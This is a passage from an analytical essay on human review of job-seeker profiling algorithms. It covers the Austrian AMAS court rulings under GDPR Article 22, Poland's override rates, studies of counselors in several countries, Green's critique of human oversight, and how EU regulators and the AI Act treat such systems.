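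The court relied on the personal interview and the training on what the model missed, which were supposed to keep counselors from leaning on the estimate. It also relied on the monitoring, the plausibility checks and the ombudspersons, which were supposed to catch mistakes afterwards. The software's inability to overwrite a counselor's correction counted in the AMS's favor as well.

These findings answered part of what the higher court had asked. They described the procedure and named factors other than the estimate, but gave little indication of how much weight those factors would have carried. The evidence in PPC Land's account concerns what the AMS instructed, taught and planned. The account mentions no testimony from counselors or job seekers and no figures from the trial.

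The authority had cited expert reports on automation bias and argued that the estimate could influence counselors without their noticing. The court replied that the AMS had taken enough precautions. It saw no indication that counselors would treat the estimate as decisive despite clear instructions and controls.

The court dealt with the lack of regular use by judging the system as the AMS had designed it and asking whether there was reason to expect counselors to ignore the design. Evidence that they would was hard to find without a record of practice. General research on automation bias was available, but the court evidently did not think it proved anything about AMS counselors.

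The authority also repeated its argument that the information added by profiling needed express authorization, and the court rejected this too. BayLfD's *Privacy in Bavaria* (2025), a newsletter from Bavaria's data protection commissioner, lists the ruling as one on how Article 22 relates to Article 6, which sets out the GDPR's grounds for processing personal data. The AMS had such a ground and, because the court held that counselors made the decisions, did not need the additional permission for automated ones.

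### Whether instructions are enough

The best argument for the court's approach is that it had to judge AMAS before the system had gone into regular use. An agency could hardly start anything if it first had to prove how its staff would behave. The authority had stopped AMAS because of what might happen, so it seems fair to judge the system by the precautions taken to prevent that.

Instructions also matter in a public agency. A counselor whose manager complained that she changed too many group assignments could have pointed to a binding guideline that told her to use her own judgment. Besides declaring that humans decide, the AMS had foreseen that some counselors would accept every estimate and had planned to look for them. If a court gave no weight to such precautions, agencies would have little reason to take them.

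The argument against the AMS's case begins with the higher court's 2023 judgment, which said that instructions and training did not rule out the estimate being decisive. Monitoring and ombudspersons strengthened the AMS's case, but they too existed mainly as plans. Monitoring also requires someone to check the records, and nobody has shown that a manager in the trial ever questioned a counselor for agreeing with the estimate too often.

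Polish counselors also formally had the final say but rarely overrode the profiling result, so a rule giving counselors the final say is poor evidence of who decides in practice.

NEGZ's *Art. 22 DSGVO als Show-Stopper für KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a set of slides by the lawyer David Wagner, says that agencies need great effort to prove that they counteract automation bias effectively. The AMS seems to have managed with much less. It showed that it had taken measures against the bias, but not that they worked.

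Much therefore depends on who should bear the consequences when evidence is missing. In the SCHUFA judgment, the EU court repeated that whoever processes personal data must be able to prove compliance with the GDPR's principles. By that standard, finding no signs of a problem is not enough. The AMS's head says that the ban forced it to delete the data, and it would be harsh to punish the agency for obeying. But the AMS could have kept the trial's override rate without identifying anyone.

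Once a scoring system is in use, courts can examine how it is used in practice. In a decision published by the privacy organization noyb (2025), Austria's data protection authority held that a credit bureau had violated Article 22 by automatically calculating and passing on a score. In another credit case, before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the lower court had found from the evidence that the score was a decisive factor in how a company dealt with its customer. For AMAS there was no practice to examine, so the same question had to be answered from guidelines and training materials.

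The 2025 ruling is best read as permission to start using the system. If the AMS had launched it and later shortened the interviews or stopped monitoring counselors, the estimate could have become decisive without any change to the software. The court's finding, which was based on the guidelines, would then have been out of date, and the authority would have had good reason to look again, this time at what counselors did.

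Parliament could have given job seekers firmer protection. Wagner notes that training, a statutory rule and an easily accessible remedy in every AMS office would also have met the exception for automated decisions. The AMS could then have used the system lawfully even if its estimates had proved decisive. It also could not have dropped the safeguards by editing a guideline.

### After the rulings

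The AMS got no use out of either victory because it had already deleted the system. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said in a statement reported by The International that the authority's order had forbidden the agency to store the data as well as to use the system. The deletion in the fall of 2020 destroyed work that Kopf valued at around €2.5 million. The AMS first won back the right to use the system in court that December.

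Kopf's explanation does not make clear why the AMS had to delete its work months before the ban took effect on January 1, 2021, when it was challenging the ban. The agency may have needed the time to wind the project down, or it may have expected to lose.

Kopf said the 2025 ruling confirmed that the AMS had acted lawfully. He complained that public "prejudgments" had damaged the debate and undermined trust in institutions. His point about the GDPR is fair, but the ruling did not show that the system would have helped job seekers. Later research on the programs suggests that the system's plan for the low group was a mistake.

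AMAS was no longer in use by the time of the ruling, although Eurofound writes that the ruling supports its "continued use". According to VOL.AT, Kopf ruled out reviving it because too much time had passed, and said that one would probably use AI today instead of regression calculations. The AMS was still doing its own research and exchanging ideas with employment services in other European countries, but Kopf announced no successor.

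In its September 2025 ruling, the Federal Administrative Court did not allow an ordinary appeal. The data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one, but it would have to persuade the Verwaltungsgerichtshof that the case raised an important legal question. The contents pages of the authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (Datenschutzbehörde, 2026), list five decisions by the Verwaltungsgerichtshof. All five have case numbers from 2024 or earlier, so none can be an appeal against that ruling. An appeal might still have been pending at the end of the year, but because the system was gone, winning could have done little more than clarify the rule for a future system.

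## How to tell whether a power to override is real

A counselor may leave a computed group in place because she agrees with it, or because she disagrees and does nothing. The override rate cannot separate the two, because it is a product:

*override rate* = *share of cases in which counselors disagree* × *share of those disagreements they act on*

In the first months of profiling in Poland, the override rate was 0.58 percent. Two very different offices could both report that rate. The table shows what would happen in each for every 1,000 people profiled.

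| | Counselors disagree | They change the profile | They leave a profile they think is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 10 cases (1%) | 5.8 cases (58% of disagreements) | 4.2 cases |
| Office B | 100 cases (10%) | 5.8 cases (5.8% of disagreements) | 94.2 cases |

In office A, counselors who see a reason to override a profile do so more than half the time. In office B they almost never do, and 94 people in every thousand get help according to a profile that their own counselor thinks is wrong. In Poland, counselors' responses to the 2019 survey fit office A, but the ministry's expectation that new cut-offs would move more than a tenth of the unemployed fits office B better. Neither factor in the formula includes the judgment that counselors used when they entered the profiling answers.

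A high override rate is no easier to interpret. Suppose the software puts 100 of 1,000 people in the wrong group. One counselor changes 60 results. She corrects 50 mistakes but makes 10 correct results wrong, so the number of people in the right group rises from 900 to 940. Another counselor changes 120 results. She corrects 30 mistakes but makes 90 correct results wrong, so the number falls from 900 to 840. The second counselor overrides the software twice as often, but job seekers would be better off if she couldn't. She may have poor judgment, favor people she likes, or have a manager who takes frequent agreement with the software as a sign of laziness.

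### What an agency could measure

Four measurements would help distinguish these possibilities: what the counselor chooses before she sees the result, how she reacts to planted errors, what later happens to the people whose group she changed, and how offices differ. The table shows what three of them would probably reveal about a low override rate.

| Reason for the low rate | Counselor's choice before seeing the result | Planted errors | Differences between similar offices |
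|---|---|---|---|
| Counselors agree with the results | mostly the same as the computed group | mostly corrected | small |
| They disagree but are afraid to say so | often different | noticed but seldom corrected | large if some managers are stricter |
| They have stopped checking | often different | missed | small if all offices are equally busy |

The counselor's own choice is the most informative of these. She interviews the job seeker and records a group, the software then shows its result, and she makes the final decision. Suppose counselors do this in 1,000 cases. They initially choose a different group from the software in 150 cases (15 percent), and keep their choice in 30 of those (20 percent) after seeing the result. The override rate is therefore 3 percent. The 120 cases in which they switched to the software's group need a closer look, since changing one's mind after seeing a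 good forecast is sensible. If the agency hides the result in a random half of cases, it can also compare what happens to job seekers whose counselors did and didn't see it.

The Swiss pilot in Fribourg worked much like this. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyzes 3,183 job seekers and 86 counselors from October 2013 to February 2014. Counselors first forecast how long each person would be unemployed, then saw the model's forecast in a random half of cases. In those cases, the counselors had expected 139 days on average and the model predicted 158.

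The predictions made counselors more likely to schedule a second meeting within a month with people whose predicted unemployment was short, and those people left unemployment sooner. The canton had wanted counselors to give more attention to people at risk of long unemployment. Arni and Körtner think that counselors were protecting their reputations, because once supervisors could see which cases were supposed to be easy, a person who had a good forecast and was still unemployed months later made the counselor look bad. They developed this explanation to account for the results, so it needs a test of its own. But the experiment does show that a forecast can affect who gets help even when counselors have no computed group to accept or reject, an effect that a count of overrides would miss.

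An organization can test whether counselors are paying attention by deliberately giving them misleading data or results and checking whether they notice. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft guide for organizations that use algorithms, calls this mystery shopping. Ten invented files, each with a planted error, would be enough to identify a counselor who has stopped looking, because someone who catches half of planted errors has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing ten in a row. Using invented files also avoids sending a real person to the wrong program.

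Planted errors can't show whether counselors will override a profile that the software calculated correctly, and this limit matters for Poland. A counselor might notice that the software has the wrong birth year for the 54-year-old warehouse worker, yet still leave him in profile III when it has added up his 60 points correctly and the problem is the rule itself. An agency that relied only on planted errors could conclude that its counselors were alert and never learn that they were afraid to disagree.

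In a system like Austria's, which forecasts employment, following up the people whose group a counselor changed would show whether the counselor or the software had been right. Poland's points system did not forecast employment, so the ministry would have needed another standard, such as the opinion of two experienced counselors who had an hour with each person instead of five minutes.

The agency can easily measure differences between offices because it already has the data, but it must allow for chance. If counselors change 1 percent of results, offices that profile 500 people each will average five changes, and about 96 percent of them will have between one and nine. If offices with similar job seekers differ by more than that, something inside the offices, such as the manager, the training or the workload, is affecting the rate, though the comparison cannot show which office has the right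 one.

### Tools that counselors ignored

The Polish case suggests that counselors defer to software too readily. Swiss counselors did the opposite in a 2005 trial described in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009). The software predicted how many months of stable employment each job seeker would have in the twelve months after starting each kind of program, or none for the time being, rather than sorting people into groups. In one example, it predicted 6.7 months without a program, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with job-search training. The screen marked the best options in green and the worst in red.

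The trial took place in 21 employment offices. In each office, the researchers randomly gave about half of the regular counselors access to the predictions. In total, 146 counselors had access and 137 did not. The software also calculated predictions for the second group's clients, but their counselors never saw them. The counselors with access had a one-hour introduction and kept complete freedom to choose.

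Counselors made little use of the predictions. The system logged every visit, and counselors looked at the predictions for only 37 percent of their job seekers. Twenty-one counselors never looked at any. In Geneva, hardly any counselors looked at them, so the researchers left that region out of most of the analysis.

The researchers then checked how often the first program a counselor chose within 90 days, or the choice of no program, matched the software's top recommendation. The match rate was 12 percent both for job seekers whose counselors had access to the software and for those whose counselors did not. When the researchers counted a match with any program that the software rated as significantly better than the rest, the rate was 29 percent in both groups.

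Counselors with access to the prediction departed from the top recommendation in 88 percent of cases, but they had not opened the prediction for most of these people, and colleagues without access departed from it just as often. The 12 percent of matches are not evidence of deference, because the same share matched by coincidence among colleagues without access. Without this comparison group, an agency could easily mistake the 88 percent for evidence of independent judgment.

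Behncke and colleagues rule out a harmless explanation, that counselors already chose what the software would have recommended, because the two patterns of choice were very different. They think counselors either trusted their own experience more or feared that the tool would later limit their freedom. Similar fears had helped stop a Canadian system, developed between 1994 and 1999, before anyone used it in the field. Staff were to keep full discretion, but they saw the system as a threat to their jobs. There were also worries about data security. The database no longer existed by 2002.

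Some Swiss counselors may also have been pursuing goals other than the one the software was designed to maximize, which was months in stable employment over the next year. In a survey that Behncke and colleagues cite, around 40 percent of Swiss counselors said their main aim for low-skilled clients was to improve the client's personal situation. Only 25 percent named a rapid return to work, the goal the law emphasized. A counselor who rejects the top recommendation and sends an isolated man to a course for company and routine is not making a forecasting error, though the law may not allow her to put his well-being first.

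Behncke and colleagues suggest paying counselors bonuses to follow the predictions during a pilot. Such a pilot could test whether the predictions help job seekers, which the Swiss trial could not do because the choice of programs never changed. But it could not also show how counselors use their discretion. An agency that wants to learn both would need two trials, or one trial with separate groups.

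### Whether overrides improved the decisions

In two more recent studies, counselors did change results, and the researchers could compare those changes with what happened later. In both studies, the findings about the average override were not encouraging.

*Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes a system in Portugal's employment service that rates people's risk of staying unemployed as low, medium or high, after which counselors assign the help. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports on an experiment with the same three ratings. It does not name the country, but the software was in Portuguese. From October 2019 to June 2020, 156 counselors in six job centers saw each new client's rating and could keep or replace it. In three of the centers, they also saw the characteristics that had most affected the rating.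 The researchers collected the outcomes in December 2021.

Wan and colleagues analyze 5,728 cases in which the model predicted long-term unemployment (a year or more without work). In the centers without explanations, counselors who changed the rating were usually less accurate than those who kept it. After adjusting for risk score, the gap in accuracy was about 43 percentage points for people whose college education was not among the main reasons for their rating.

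As with the AMS's low group, the changes help if more than half of them are right. Given the 43-point gap, that would require the ratings counselors kept to be right more than 93 percent of the time, which is very high for a forecast of this kind. Most of the changes in this group were therefore probably mistakes, though the gap alone does not prove that they did harm.

Counselors' judgments differed most clearly from the model's ratings on education. The counselors seemed to believe that a college degree protected people from long unemployment, but in the model a degree was associated with higher risk. Among people whose degree had raised their risk rating, the accuracy gap was about 16 points in the centers without explanations and more than 27 points where the screen mentioned the degree. Seeing the reason apparently led counselors to dispute the effect of that one characteristic and pay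 less attention to the others.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers assigned whole centers to each version, and with three centers per version, ordinary differences between centers could account for some of the result. The pandemic also began halfway through the study. A counselor who in February 2020 expected a waiter with a good work history to find a job may have had sound reasons and still been wrong because the restaurants closed.

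The working paper *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) uses 2022 records from the regular use of Sweden's software. The software predicted each person's chance of finding work and recommended either an active program or an independent job search. Counselors made the final decision and had to record a reason when they departed from a recommendation for a particular program.

To judge such decisions, we need to know how people would have done under the other choice. If a counselor sends a woman to a program and she finds work, nobody can observe whether she would have found it anyway. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Rambjer got around it by using the Swedish booking system, in which job seekers picked a time for a remote meeting without knowing which counselor would take it, so each counselor got a more or less random selection of people. Some counselors sent many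 of them to programs and others only a few, and Rambjer used these differences to estimate how people would have fared if counselors had always followed the software.

If programs go to the people who need them most, as the service wanted, a large share of those left to search alone should find jobs. This share was 1.3 percentage points lower under the counselors' decisions than it would have been under the software's recommendations. Only 20 percent of counselors did better than the software. Rambjer also tested whether counselors made up for this by choosing the people who would gain most from a program, and found that departing from the recommendations lowered employment overall.

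Poor forecasting does not seem to be the whole explanation. When counselors let someone search alone and gave good job prospects as the reason, they chose better than chance. They must also have had other aims. Rambjer finds that the software recommended programs to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and that counselors moved places toward people born in Sweden. Employment then fell among those natives and stayed the same among immigrants. The counselors may have been trying to correct an unfair tool or may have favored natives, and the override rate would be the same in both cases.

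The Flemish service in Belgium provides some evidence on the other side. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compares people whom an algorithm selected for counseling with people whom counselors selected and people who asked for it themselves. The algorithm selected only a small fraction of them. Counselors appeared to know useful things about people's job prospects that the risk score did not include. Rambjer objects that the Flemish study does not account for how counselors' own decisions affected the outcomes, so its evidence is weaker than the Swedish evidence. But the two findings are compatible, because counselors can know something that the software lacks and still make worse decisions on average if they also override it for bad reasons.

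### Green's case against relying on human review

These results support part of a broader criticism by Ben Green, whose paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. The rest ask for human discretion or for "meaningful" human involvement.

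Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. London police officers who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release. Training does not remove automation bias, and explanations can increase people's trust even in wrong recommendations.

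The second claim follows from the first. If human review does not work, requiring it makes a bad algorithm look safe. Officials can answer every objection by pointing to the person who has the final say, and when something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the people who bought or designed the system. The Polish ministry's appeal to its low override rate fits this description closely.

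Green also rejects the idea that frequent overrides are a good sign. Green argues that an agency should improve an algorithm that needs many corrections, or stop using it if it can't be improved. This is persuasive for a fault that affects thousands of people in the same way, such as the 7 points for speaking no foreign language. It is less persuasive for the warehouse worker's lead at a local firm, because no database contains that fact and the agency can hardly abandon every general rule that fails to anticipate such facts.

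There is also evidence that reviewers can catch errors. Green mentions a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistakes made by a tool that scores reports of child abuse and neglect. Rambjer cites another study in social services in which people and an algorithm did better together. Defenders of human review can reasonably say that much of the contrary evidence comes from badly designed arrangements, in which people had little time, no feedback and no information except the score. Wan and colleagues note that the counselors in their study never learned whether their assessments had been right.

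All of this is consistent with Green's claim that human review is unreliable, which allows for some successes. The success in Allegheny also does not show how counselors at an employment service will perform. Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned form of review works, and to win public approval for that justification. Austria would have had to publish the results of its trial, including the override rate and its effect on accuracy, before the nationwide launch. Defenders of well-designed review should not object, since the same figures would show whether the design works.

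If the Swedish results mean that following the software would have placed people better, an agency could use them to argue for taking the decision away from counselors altogether. Green opposes that too, because officials should respond to a person's circumstances and general rules cannot. On this view, job seekers are owed individual treatment even if counselors are no more accurate than the software, but people who rely on this argument should admit that individual treatment may reduce accuracy.

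### What European regulators look for

Three European texts give criteria for human review, and they differ in what they ask and in their legal force.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is a discussion paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation. It defines human oversight as meaningful if it actively improves the quality of decisions, and as effective if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm.

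The Dutch authority's guide explains when a person's involvement is enough to keep a decision outside Article 22. The March 2025 draft covers whether staff have time, training and access to the relevant facts, and whether they can reject a result without fear. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the authority published the final guidance on July 23, 2025, with the same four parts as the draft.

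Of the three, only the EU's AI Act is itself law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a result, and the article mentions automation bias.

| | EDPS | Dutch Data Protection Authority, March draft | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | none | guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR | binding for high-risk AI systems |
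| Main question | Does the person improve the decision? | Can the person really influence it? | Does the design allow effective oversight? |
| Sign of trouble | staff rely heavily on the recommendation | too little time, fear of blame, routine acceptance | staff cannot understand or reverse results |
| Suggested check | treat the system as automated if staff rely on it heavily | count overrides, hide results, plant errors, track complaints | no fixed override rate |

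The EDPS standard is the most demanding because it depends on results, whereas the test in the SCHUFA judgment is how strongly a decision draws on the score. If a counselor changes every third result at random, her decisions may not draw strongly enough on the score to count as automated, but they are worse than the software's, so her oversight is not effective in the EDPS's sense. A careful counselor who assesses everyone herself and finds that an excellent model is nearly always right will almost never override it, but her power to do so is real. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign of automation, which would put her in the same category as a colleague who approves results without reading them.

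The Dutch draft avoids that mistake by calling the override rate a starting point for investigation. It proposes that staff sometimes decide before seeing the computed result and sometimes work without it. It also recommends mixing randomly chosen people with those the algorithm has selected, so that staff cannot assume that everyone before them is a risk. It warns that monitoring can itself make staff less willing to disagree, a danger in both the Polish and the Austrian procedures.

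The Dutch authority's draft uses Poland as an example of a power to override that exists only formally. It repeats the account of an employee from the pilot study, who recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles because "the Ministry will check it." Austria's plan would have done much better on the Dutch questions because it included training, complaint channels and monitoring. It would have done worse on the order in which information is presented, and nobody could have answered the questions about actual use.

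The explanations that regulators ask for may not help. The EDPS wants systems to give staff a confidence score and a clear reason for each result. Counselors do need some idea of how a result came about to disagree with it sensibly. But the experiment by Wan and colleagues suggests that a list of characteristics can lead people to argue about the wrong thing, so an agency should test an explanation on its own staff before counting it as a safeguard.

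### Whether the AI Act would cover the two systems

Article 14 would matter to an employment service only if the article applied, the system counted as AI, and the system was high-risk.

The EU AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most of its rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the kind of system an employment service would use. Anyone relying on Article 14 in December 2026 has to check which timetable is in force, because the delay would give agencies about another year.

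The Act lists among its high-risk uses systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services. A system that controls access to training and subsidized jobs could well fall into this category, although an agency might argue that training such as a forklift course is not an essential service.

The definition of AI is the harder problem. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its inputs how to produce results such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

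Poland's questionnaire was almost certainly such a system. The ministry's team used pilot data to adjust the points and limits, but people made those adjustments, and the software applied them without inferring anything. Under this reading, Article 14 would not protect a Polish job seeker if the government brought the same questionnaire back.

It is less clear whether the Act covers Austria's model. The model drew its forecasts from the records of earlier job seekers, which looks like inference in the Act's sense. But the Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some simple statistical methods, and they mention linear and logistic regression among the established techniques that can fall outside the Act's definition. The AMS could also have pointed out that its working system did not use the regression but looked up the share of similar people who had found work. However, the guidelines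 are not binding, and an exemption for simple statistics seems meant for harmless averages, not for a forecast that helps decide who gets training. A court would have good grounds to include AMAS, but the outcome is uncertain.

If courts read the definition this way, the Act would cover the Austrian system but not the Polish one. The Austrian system let counselors give many kinds of help without changing a job seeker's group, which the Polish system did not allow. The risk to a job seeker does not depend on whether a computer learned the weights or an official chose them.

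Article 22 of the GDPR does not have this gap, because it applies to any automated processing. The Dutch draft covers both types of system and says meaningful human intervention is generally easy to organize when an algorithm follows fixed rules, because staff can understand how it works. Polish counselors rarely overrode the results even though their system used fixed rules.
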